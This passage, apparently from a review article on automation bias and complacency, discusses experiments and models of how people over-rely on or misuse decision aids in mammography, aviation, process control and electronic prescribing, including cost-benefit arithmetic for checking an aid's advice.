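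To hide how bad the tool had become, the researchers kept the number of cases the same as in each of the trial's sets, and the number of correctly marked cancers about the same. All 20 readers had taken part in the trial, and the researchers wanted them to treat the new set like the earlier ones. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers suspected the cases might be very hard, so they ran a second study in which 19 other readers saw the same films without the computer's output.

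The cases were hard, but their difficulty only partly explained the missed cancers. Readers without the tool detected 46% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while readers with the tool detected 21%. The readers were practising professionals who had been told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the computer's output.

Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two conditions at random, and the groups might have differed in skill. But 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, the most highly qualified kind of reader in the trial, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. Any advantage from qualifications should therefore have gone to the group with the tool, which did worse. The mix of cases is a more serious limit. Half the women in the set had cancer, and the tool missed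 two-thirds of those cancers. The fall from 46% to 21% therefore shows what can happen when the tool marks nothing on a cancer, but not how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

Whether the readers were careless is also debatable. The tool marked so many harmless features that only 27% of the healthy cases in the set had no marks. In earlier evaluations it had correctly marked about 90% of cancers, so at most about 10% could have had no marks. Going by those figures, a reader could reasonably relax somewhat when a mammogram had no marks, because the odds of cancer would be at least 60% lower. In the UK trial, however, the tool had missed roughly 30% of the cancers, so the absence of marks might have been very weak evidence against cancer.

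Members of the same group later argued that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a misunderstanding of why people make these errors (Alberdi et al., 2009). They also warned that the usual responses, training and changes in procedure, do not address all the causes.

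## The attention model of complacency and automation bias

Experiments with and without an aid show that aids cause errors, but don't explain why. People may rely too much on an aid because it saves effort or because they overrate the machine. In their 1996 chapter, Mosier and Skitka added a third reason, that people may feel the aid shares responsibility for the result. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues matched the three reasons to processes that make groups of people less productive than they should be.

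### Effort, authority and responsibility

Saving effort is the simplest of the three. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which many pilots who received a poor route plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare the aid's ability with their own, so even a very reliable aid will have little influence on someone who thinks she is better. People can misjudge both, since they tend to overrate their own performance and also expect a lot of machines. Students who were about to search 200 photographs for a camouflaged soldier predicted that an automated detector would make about 14 errors and a human helper about 46.

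The argument about responsibility comes from research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty, members of nine-person groups thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone did. The effect disappeared when the object was a detached doorknob, presumably because the task was hard enough for everyone to feel needed. Someone who thinks an automated aid is better at the job may feel unneeded and make less effort. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to make even less effort when they are tired, bored or busy with other tasks, and more when success matters to them. They suggest that misuse "may not exist at all" among soldiers in combat.

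Dzindolet and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their framework. In one experiment, students saw each photograph for three-quarters of a second, then saw the detector's verdict, and then answered. The estimated error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right, which the researchers interpret as more misuse than disuse. But anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong. For example, a student who sensibly followed a 90% accurate detector every time would be wrong exactly when the detector was.

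In other experiments, the students answered before they saw the verdict. Afterwards they chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector did far better, 81% chose their own. That is a striking case of disuse, but some students explained that earning the reward themselves seemed fairer. A choice about payment may be weak evidence of how people use advice during the task.

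### From complacency potential to error

The three explanations concern why a person might be inclined to rely on an aid. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model in which attention links that inclination to the error. Suppose a pharmacist uses a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and recommends changes.

The model starts with her complacency potential, meaning her readiness to leave the checking to the program. This potential depends on the program's properties, such as its reliability and consistency, on her traits, such as her general attitude to machines, and on her experience with the program. A high potential does not by itself make her complacent, and on a quiet morning she may still read every prescription closely. But when there is a queue at the counter and the phone is ringing, she gives those tasks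 the attention that the prescriptions would otherwise have had. Her state, such as how tired or motivated she is, also affects whether this happens.

Nobody will notice the change as long as the program is right. But if it misses a dangerous combination, she may hand over the drugs (an omission error), and if it wrongly recommends doubling a dose, she may double it (a commission error). Both errors can come from the same loss of attention, though Parasuraman and Manzey don't claim that attention explains everything. A pharmacist could also read the prescription carefully and see the problem, but give it too little weight.

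In one feedback loop, every time she skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she has one more reason to think that skipping is safe, which raises her complacency potential. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. If the program is wrong once in 1,000 prescriptions, she will get up to 999 such reasons for every warning. In the other loop, she catches the program in an error or suffers the consequences of missing one, so her complacency potential falls and she checks more.

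The model's most testable claim is that complacency requires competing tasks. This claim fits the flight simulation in which people caught nearly all the automation's failures when monitoring was their only job. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a similar result from Thackray and Touchstone, who found no difference in failure detection between people with and without an aid when they had a single task.

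The part of the model about personal traits has less support. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 20-item questionnaire for measuring complacency potential. One item states that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. Prinzel and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 40 students, who then monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Those with high scores did worse at monitoring, as the model predicts, but they also did worse at tracking. If they had simply moved their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, their tracking should have benefited. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.709 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The complacency questionnaire may therefore measure absent-mindedness as much as a readiness to rely on machines.

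Fatigue is also hard to fit into the model. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that tired people will rely more on automation, because another task takes them more effort. But the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey describes an experiment in which sleep-deprived people were more careful with an aid than rested people, possibly because they knew they were tired and compensated. The model is compatible with either result, since it includes the operator's state but doesn't specify the direction of its effect. Parasuraman and Manzey describe it as a "heuristic framework" for further research.

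Attention is not the only possible explanation for the basic findings. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of human performance that draws on connectionism, in which networks of simple units learn by adjusting the links between them. The model reproduces the complacency effect, including the difference between constant and variable reliability. Counting missed failures therefore can't establish that people stopped paying attention; researchers need to record what people looked at and took in.

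### Looking without taking in

Manzey's group did this with its simulated life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a space capsule within range until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve. An alarm then sounds and the aid proposes a diagnosis. The operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for only ten seconds. The computer logs every click. Meanwhile, the operator must write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random.

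In the first of two experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, 42 engineering students diagnosed faults with an aid and 14 without one. The researchers told those with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

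The logs showed that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right, while students who caught the error spent longer. This difference doesn't explain much by itself, since people naturally slow down once they notice that something doesn't fit, but it suggests that the 11 hadn't noticed anything wrong.

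The second experiment tested this more directly, with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and how those readings related to one another. Eleven students had followed the aid, and their errors had three different sources:

| What the student did | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
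| Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and still followed the aid | 1 |

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had viewed all the information needed to reject it. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error in the second experiment had trouble recalling the readings, so poor memory alone is an unlikely explanation.

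Manzey and colleagues compare the four cases to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to see it. However, three of the four students, rather than being unable to recall the nitrogen flow, said it had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were correct. It was actually much lower. As with the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire, it isn't clear whether these students misread the value or filled it in afterwards. A lapse of attention could still be the underlying cause, but expectation seems to have shaped what they reported.

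Only one student here showed the third source, knowingly discounting the evidence, and he couldn't give a clear reason for his decision. It may be more common elsewhere, because these life-support readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and a student who understood them had little reason to side with the aid.

The second experiment also tested the feedback loops. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the others saw no failure until the end. When the aid failed at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking stayed high even as trust returned, and students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary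 readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. One failure had a lasting effect on what people did, at least over a couple of hours, which is the main reason for including failures in training.

Learned carelessness explained the results much less well. If carelessness builds up with every correct diagnosis, a longer run of them should lead to more errors. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only 3 of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what learned carelessness predicts. In the first experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but they dropped the ones that were useful but not necessary, which looks more like learning to work efficiently. Carelessness might take months to develop, which experiments this short could not rule out.

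Other studies complicate the correcting loop. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which students were no less likely to use an automated system after it had failed. In a follow-up, a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the period of failure. Dzindolet and colleagues report that in Lee and Moray's study, people running a simulated juice pasteurisation plant seldom switched between automatic and manual control, even after faults. But these studies measured whether people left the automation on, and people can do that while watching it more closely.

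### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In a 2000 paper, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling people complacent for missing failures. It makes sense to check a reliable system only rarely, and anyone who does so will miss some failures. Aerossurance quotes their view that the word blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

Some simple arithmetic shows the force of the objection. A check is worth making when

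chance that the aid is wrong × cost of missing the error > cost of the check

If the pharmacist's program is wrong once in 1,000 prescriptions and a full check takes 30 seconds, checking everything takes 30,000 seconds, or more than eight hours, for each error she finds. That time is worth spending if the error could kill a patient, but she should spend it on something else if the error would only mean reprinting a label. Researchers who count only missed errors can't tell whether someone was careless or sensibly skipped the check.

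Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to compare people's monitoring with an optimal strategy, which they called "eutactic". Following this idea, Manzey's group worked out which readings, usually two to four, a student needed to confirm the diagnosis of each fault in the life-support system. They then scored the student on the share of those readings opened. This measures checking separately from its outcome, so a student who reached the right diagnosis by luck, without checking anything, would score zero.

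This answers the objection only in part. The students who skipped necessary readings did less than the researchers had told them to, and most of those readings were only a click away. But the standard defines a complete check without accounting for the student's time or how often the aid fails, so it doesn't establish whether a complete check is worthwhile. A student who skipped one reading to keep up with the carbon dioxide log fell short of the standard but may still have made a reasonable choice. The shortfall was also small, since students opened well over 90% of the necessary readings on average.

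In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and compared it with data from earlier experiments. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. If that held generally, it would undercut the argument that reliable systems should be checked less often. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the best strategy in the model, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this did not fit complacency as the explanation for the participants' poor performance.

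The students who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction can't be defended as saving time on checks, because they had already spent that time. Yet they get perfect checking scores, because those scores are based on clicks. The best evidence against Moray and Inagaki's defence of the operator therefore comes from the questions about what students had taken in, since comparing their checking with a standard doesn't reveal this failure.

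### Wrong advice and missing advice

If complacency and automation bias both come from reduced attention, people should have trouble whether an aid gives wrong advice or stops giving advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two failures in another simulation of process control. An aid worked perfectly for several trials, then unexpectedly gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group never had an aid. Earlier comparisons had been hard to interpret because people had reason to expect one kind of failure more than the other.

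People took longer and were somewhat less accurate when the expected advice was missing, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* also reports that people did significantly worse at both tasks when a diagnostic aid first failed.

Wickens and colleagues attribute the harm from wrong advice to automation bias and the harm from missing advice to complacency. Wrong advice did more harm, but that doesn't show that automation bias and complacency are separate phenomena. Someone who is used to getting a diagnosis and suddenly gets none can easily tell that she must work it out herself. Wrong advice gives her no such sign, and it offers an answer she can accept at once. Lapsed attention alone could therefore produce a larger effect for wrong advice. The results are consistent with both the attention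 model and two separate mechanisms.

A small experiment from Manzey's group is better evidence for some separation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a process-control simulation. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others only heard that failures might occur. The experience made people more watchful for missed alarms and reduced omission errors, but it did not affect how well they checked diagnoses or how many commission errors they made. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. Still, the result suggests that people learn to distrust the particular function that failed, whereas the model has a single complacency potential for the whole aid.

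### People who cannot check

The attention model applies to people who could have caught the error if they had attended to the evidence. The students in the life-support experiments had hours of training, and in the first experiment they had to pass a test to take part. The model doesn't apply to a traveller who relies on a translation app in a language she can't read, because she could study the original text with complete attention and still not know that the translation was wrong. The same is true of Bainbridge's plant operator, who has to approve decisions he couldn't have made himself. Both need evidence they can understand, or someone else to do the checking.

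The model also explains little about disuse, which Dzindolet's framework covers, and it is less certain to apply when the evidence is ambiguous. A life-support reading is either consistent with the diagnosis or not, but someone who sees a faint shadow on a mammogram must still judge whether it is cancer. The reader can examine the shadow closely, notice that the computer hasn't marked it, and decide that it is harmless. Asking what the reader saw would not show whether that decision came from bias or honest judgement.

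## How reliability, degree of automation and the cost of checking set the risk

The attention model predicts errors when other tasks compete with checking the aid's advice. Other accounts predict more errors when the aid takes over more of the job, when that advice is hard to check, or when the aid is nearly always right.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

The degree of automation is how much of the work a system does. It rises when the system helps at a later stage of a task, and also when it leaves less to the person within a stage. A hospital computer, for example, can help at four stages. It can draw a nurse's attention to abnormal readings, combine the readings into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through a pump. Within a single stage, a collision-avoidance aid may offer a pilot the choice of climbing or turning left, or it may give only an instruction to climb.

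*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) sums up the "lumberjack" hypothesis as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". As the degree of automation rises, people perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe and defend. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, and treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. When there are no ties, the formula is:

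tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and performance after a failure gets worse at each step. In all three pairs, the higher level of automation goes with worse performance, so tau is −3/3 = −1. If performance is still best with low automation but worst with medium, tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, because performance is better at the higher level in one pair and worse in the other two.

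When the automation worked, the average tau between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 across 16 experiments. In the nine experiments where the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34. Situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) also tended to fall as the degree of automation rose, but less consistently. Five of 11 experiments found a loss, four found no change and two found a gain.

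These figures support the direction of the hypothesis but don't show the size of the effect. An experiment that compares two degrees of automation and finds a significant difference gets a tau of 1 or −1, whether the difference is large or small.

The researchers also proposed that the risk rises sharply at the boundary between analysing information for people and recommending or choosing an action. Six of the experiments compared automation on both sides of this boundary, and in these the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six contributed to that figure, both from Manzey's group, and one of them was the life-support study in which students followed a wrong diagnosis. The other four, including Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment and one by Rovira and colleagues from 2007, contributed evidence on routine performance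 instead. The meta-analysis also cites Sarter and Schroeder as an example of the full trade-off, so the boundary has somewhat more support than the two experiments alone.

The bigger difficulty in applying the meta-analysis to automation bias is that a breakdown, unlike wrong advice, is usually obvious. The meta-analysis counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost situation awareness and combined them with results from quizzes and questionnaires. Its clearest results therefore concern people's ability to take over after a breakdown, which is a different skill from noticing that the aid is wrong.

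An experiment that Wickens describes comes closer to automation bias. It used a simplified simulation of a robotic arm that astronauts operate using three camera views. The researchers compared steering by hand, steering along an orange line that marked the right path, and an autopilot that followed the line. Participants practised for several hours and then completed six trials in which the automation worked correctly. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning about nearby hazards failed too. More automation had improved performance on the earlier trials, but the failure had much worse consequences with the autopilot. The line alone had also helped people on the earlier trials, and its failure did little harm.

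Part of that difference may arise because the autopilot would drive the arm into the table unless someone stepped in, while with the line the arm would hit the table only if someone steered it there. Wickens also suggests a deeper cause, that people remember better what they have done themselves, so those who choose each action stay more aware of the situation. If so, asking people to approve the aid's choices would not restore the awareness they lose when they stop choosing.

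### The dispute over realistic control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the hypothesis on licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with a computerised procedure system, which ran at three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

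Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple work to complex work. In an earlier exchange, they had endorsed the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind. On that view, a trend among students doing a simplified task may be weak evidence of what happens in a control room, however many experiments confirm it.

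Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated emergency involved the wrong kind of failure. The hypothesis concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong instructions, but in the simulation a valve in the plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working. A working aid could easily help a crew deal with a faulty valve, and a more capable aid could help more.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure, and with only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, it could have missed a real effect. As automation increased, the crews' own ratings showed more of the problems that the hypothesis predicts. Wickens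 and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging because it means the experiment largely left the hypothesis untested. In practice, though, the plant and the aid are harder to separate, since a broken sensor can make a procedure system that works as designed give bad instructions. The critics are still right that there is little evidence from experts. The meta-analysis itself includes an air traffic control study by Metzger and Parasuraman that found no effect of degree of automation on any of six measures. Wickens and colleagues accept that the hypothesis's relevance to real work is an open question.

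### When advice is hard to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined whether the bias depends on "multiple-task load", the term used in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from health care. Each study had to involve people who could do the task by hand and check whether the automation was right.

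Lyell and Coiera rated each task for verification complexity, which is how hard it is to check whether the automation is correct. A pharmacist can check the patient's name on a label at a glance, but checking whether a drug is safe for that patient may require considering the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results together. The reviewers found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the aid's output was complex to verify. They concluded that the bias depends on cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, and that having other tasks to do is only one source of load.

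That would fit the 1993 flight simulation, where the failures were easy to see and people with no other task caught nearly all of them. But the review's evidence is only correlational. Diagnosis tasks differ from monitoring tasks in many ways besides how hard they are to check, and few of the 40 studies reported a statistical comparison with people who had no aid.

Two experiments varied the difficulty of checking more directly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes one by Bailey and Scerbo, in which some monitoring tasks used gauges with the danger zones marked, while harder ones used raw numbers whose limits people had to remember. People monitored less well when they had to rely on memory.

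Wickens reports the other experiment, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. The aid was right for several blocks of trials, then gave advice that would have sent an aircraft into conflict with another. An ordinary radar screen shows the aircraft from above, which makes a recommended climb hard to check. Half the participants also had a side view showing altitude. The first failure hurt performance badly among people without the side view and much less among those with it. The side view also helped a little when the aid was right, so designers don't necessarily have to give up the benefits of automation to make its failures less harmful. The experiment tested only one degree of automation, so it can't show whether a side view would cancel the lumberjack effect.

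### The prescribing experiment

Lyell's group tested verification complexity in electronic prescribing, where a program warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students in their last two years of study each prescribed medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine dangerous enough that the student should have left it out. The program let students open a standard drug reference, which had enough information to identify every such error.

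The program gave no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For the last three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
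|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students were poor at finding the errors unaided, so correct alerts helped them a great deal. When the alerts were wrong, however, the students missed far more errors than they did without any. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the students' habits stay the same, the alerts would have to be wrong for about a third of patients before the students were better off without them:

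- gain when the alerts are right: (49.1 − 8.3) + (7.4 − 5.3) = 42.9 points
- loss when they are wrong: (77.8 − 49.1) + (64.3 − 7.4) = 85.6 points
- break-even share of wrong alerts: 42.9 / (42.9 + 85.6) ≈ 33%

In the experiment, the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them, despite what the researchers had said about their accuracy. A student who believed the researchers' description and never opened the reference had little chance of discovering the errors.

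The simpler cases had three medicines and six pieces of information to consider in all, and the complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces. Surprisingly, when alerts were incorrect, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in the complex cases, but the differences were not significant. Interrupting students with a dose calculation also made no significant difference.

This doesn't refute Lyell and Coiera, because the complex cases may not have been much harder. Without alerts, students missed 45.8% of the errors in the simple cases and 48.3% in the complex ones. The researchers had also added complexity mainly by giving students more medicines to check, rather than by making each check harder. Looking up one drug takes about the same work whether there are two others on the list or seven. Bailey and Scerbo, by contrast, made each reading harder to judge.

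*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, gives more detail on checking. When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who didn't open the entry for the relevant medicine were more likely to follow an incorrect alert, but about 46% of those who checked a falsely flagged medicine still didn't prescribe it.

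Students also spent a smaller share of their time on the reference in complex cases (20%) than in simple ones (34%). The median time was 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex case and 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple one, so they read the reference for roughly a minute in either, although complex cases had eight medicines to check instead of three. This looks like the effect of load that Lyell and Coiera would expect, though it didn't produce more errors.

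In the same experiment, students who missed errors reported lower cognitive load than students who caught them, although we might expect the reverse if load caused the bias. Skipping the checking takes less effort, so low load may be a result of overreliance, but it may also be a sign that the task was easy. A single rating can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to vary the difficulty of checking to find out which is right.

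### Reliable aids and total risk

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that more accurate automation increases automation bias, making people less able to catch the remaining failures. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

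The experiments only partly support these warnings. Consistently poor automation also led to missed failures in the 1993 flight simulation, and a longer run of correct diagnoses didn't lead to more errors in Manzey's life-support simulation. The evidence that the first failure is especially dangerous is stronger than the evidence that the danger rises steadily as reliability improves.

Even if people do catch a smaller share of a better aid's errors, the aid may still be safer, because there are fewer errors to catch. Whether it is depends on two numbers:

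uncaught errors = decisions × share the aid gets wrong × share of those errors people miss

Here is an invented example with 1,000 decisions:

| Reliability of the aid | Errors | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 96% | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| 99% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

Over 1,000 cases, replacing the 90% reliable aid with the 96% one prevents 60 errors, but people miss 70% of the remaining errors instead of 20%, so the number of uncaught errors rises from 20 to 28. With the 99% aid, people miss every error, but there are only 10, the lowest total of the three. A researcher who measured only the share of errors missed would rank the 99% aid as the worst, even though it is the safest.

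In this example, the most dangerous aid is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still wrong often enough to do harm. Wiener and Curry guessed the same about moderately reliable equipment in 1980. Whether the risk peaks in a real job, and at what level of reliability, depends on how quickly people's checking falls off. People would have to catch half of the 96% aid's errors, instead of 30%, for it to match the 90% aid's total of 20.

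Whether an aid helps also depends on how many errors the person would make without it. Someone who would make 50 errors in 1,000 decisions alone is better off with any of these aids, while someone who would make 15 benefits only from the 99% aid. These comparisons leave out the errors people make by rejecting correct advice, which a full count would include.

### When a check is worth making

The arithmetic behind Moray and Inagaki's objection to the word complacency treated every check as certain to find the error. To allow for checks that fail, let p be the aid's reliability, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Checking pays when:

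cost of the check < (1 − p) × d × L

Suppose an uncaught error takes 100 minutes to fix, and a check catches 90% of errors. With a 95% reliable aid, it is worth spending up to 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 minutes on a check. With a 99% reliable aid, the limit drops to 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9 minutes, or 54 seconds. A two-minute check therefore saves time on average only with the less reliable aid.

Difficult checks take longer and are less likely to succeed. If checking catches only 54% of errors, as it did for the students who looked up a falsely flagged medicine, the limits fall to 2.7 minutes and 32 seconds. A change that makes advice easier to check, such as the controllers' side view, can therefore make checking worthwhile again without making the aid less reliable.

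The rule can also mislead people who apply it to an aid's average reliability. An aid that is right 99% of the time overall may be right only 80% of the time for patients unlike those in its training data. For those patients, a check that catches 90% of errors is worth up to 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 minutes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may give a confident wrong prediction for such a patient, and a busy clinician may not question it. A clinician who has learned from hundreds of ordinary cases that checking wastes time will then skip it for these unusual patients, for whom it matters most.

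The person who does the checking may not be the one who suffers the loss. A doctor who skips a two-minute check saves her own time, but the patient bears most of the harm if the aid is wrong. Skipping the check can therefore be sensible for a doctor in a hurry but a bad policy for the hospital.

The evidence for the various risk conditions is uneven:

| Risk condition | Model that predicts it | Strength of the evidence |
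|---|---|---|
| Other tasks compete with checking | Attention model | Good for monitoring tasks; Lyell and Coiera found the bias in single diagnostic tasks too |
| The aid recommends or carries out actions instead of only analysing information | Lumberjack hypothesis | Moderate in the laboratory, mostly for breakdowns; disputed for experts in realistic settings |
| Advice takes a lot of thought to check | Verification complexity | Moderate; the review and two experiments support it, but the prescribing experiment found no effect |
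| The aid fails for the first time after a run of correct performance | Attention model | Fairly good; one early failure made students much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis |
| The aid is highly but not perfectly reliable | Attention model, through learned carelessness | Mixed for the risk per failure; total risk also depends on how many errors remain |
| A check costs more than it is likely to save | Cost-benefit rule | The arithmetic is sound; a randomised experiment with 2,784 people found fewer corrections when correcting took more work |

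## What systematic reviews and surveys say about who over-relies

Reliability, workload and the effort of checking are features of the aid and the job. It is harder to establish whether some people are also more prone to automation bias, because most experiments are too small to compare novices with experts, or trusting people with sceptics. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many experiments or surveyed large numbers of people.

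### The 74 studies in Goddard's review

In a systematic review, researchers search the literature using rules they set in advance. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), includes a systematic review that began with 13,821 search results and kept 74 studies, most of them from healthcare and aviation. A version of the review appeared in a medical informatics journal.

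Goddard estimated the size of the effect by pooling the four studies with the highest quality scores and the most similar methods. Each study compared people who had erroneous computer output with people who had none.

| Task | Wrong decisions with the computer output | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading heart tracings (1995) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Reading heart tracings (2003) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
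| Detecting medication errors (2006) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Reading heart tracings (2009) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |

Overall, erroneous output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the summed counts, people made the wrong decision in 54% of cases with the output and 42% without it, a difference of 12 percentage points.

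In three of the four studies, participants did the same task, reading heart tracings with a computer's interpretation attached. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, which only loosely tests whether people follow wrong advice. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all decisions as independent when decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. It includes 360 readings from the 30 physicians in the 2003 study and 210 decisions from the 105 junior doctors in the 2009 study.

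The 26% figure also can't be applied to other tasks. These doctors and nurses made many of the same errors unaided, so wrong output could cause only a limited number of additional errors. The students in Skitka's study hardly ever missed an event on their own, and having an aid increased their omission errors more than thirteenfold.

In four other studies in the review, people saw wrong advice and then gave up a correct answer in 6% to 11% of all cases. In one of these studies, doctors using diagnostic software gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost a correct one in 6%.

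Goddard didn't pool the evidence on what makes people more or less prone to the bias. The conclusions about these factors, which the review calls mediators, come from comparing the studies in words, and some depend on very few of them:

- **Experience.** Eight papers dealt with this. People with little experience of the task were more likely to follow bad advice, though they also gained the most from good advice. One study found that people who knew a particular system well monitored it less carefully, so experience with the job and experience with the aid may work in opposite directions.
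- **Confidence.** In three experiments, people who were more confident in their own decisions relied less on the aid. Another study found that physicians were more likely to accept advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis.
- **Trust.** Goddard considered this possibly the strongest influence, when people trust a system more than its reliability justifies.
- **Workload and time pressure.** Both seemed to increase reliance, but one study found that people did better on harder trials, perhaps because they looked at the data more closely. The evidence on time pressure was thinner still.

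Goddard then tested several of these factors on 26 general practitioners. Each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, saw advice that was right 70% of the time, and could then change the prescription. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, although in 5.2% of cases the doctors replaced a correct prescription with a wrong one. Trust in this particular system, confidence in the decision and the difficulty of the case all influenced how often they switched, but general trust in such systems had no significant association with it. Less experienced doctors switched more often but did not make significantly more switches from a correct prescription to a wrong one. The experiment recorded only about 27 of these, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Goddard had also planned to test time pressure but dropped this because too few doctors took part.

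### Thirty-five newer experiments

Romeo and Conti reviewed experiments on AI advice, partly to see whether the earlier conclusions still held. They included only quantitative experiments on automation bias or overreliance, published in English in peer-reviewed journals between January 2015 and April 2025. They excluded preprints, theses and conference papers, which leaves out a lot of computer science, where researchers often publish at conferences. They acknowledge that their search terms missed several relevant studies, and they added others from reference lists and their own files.

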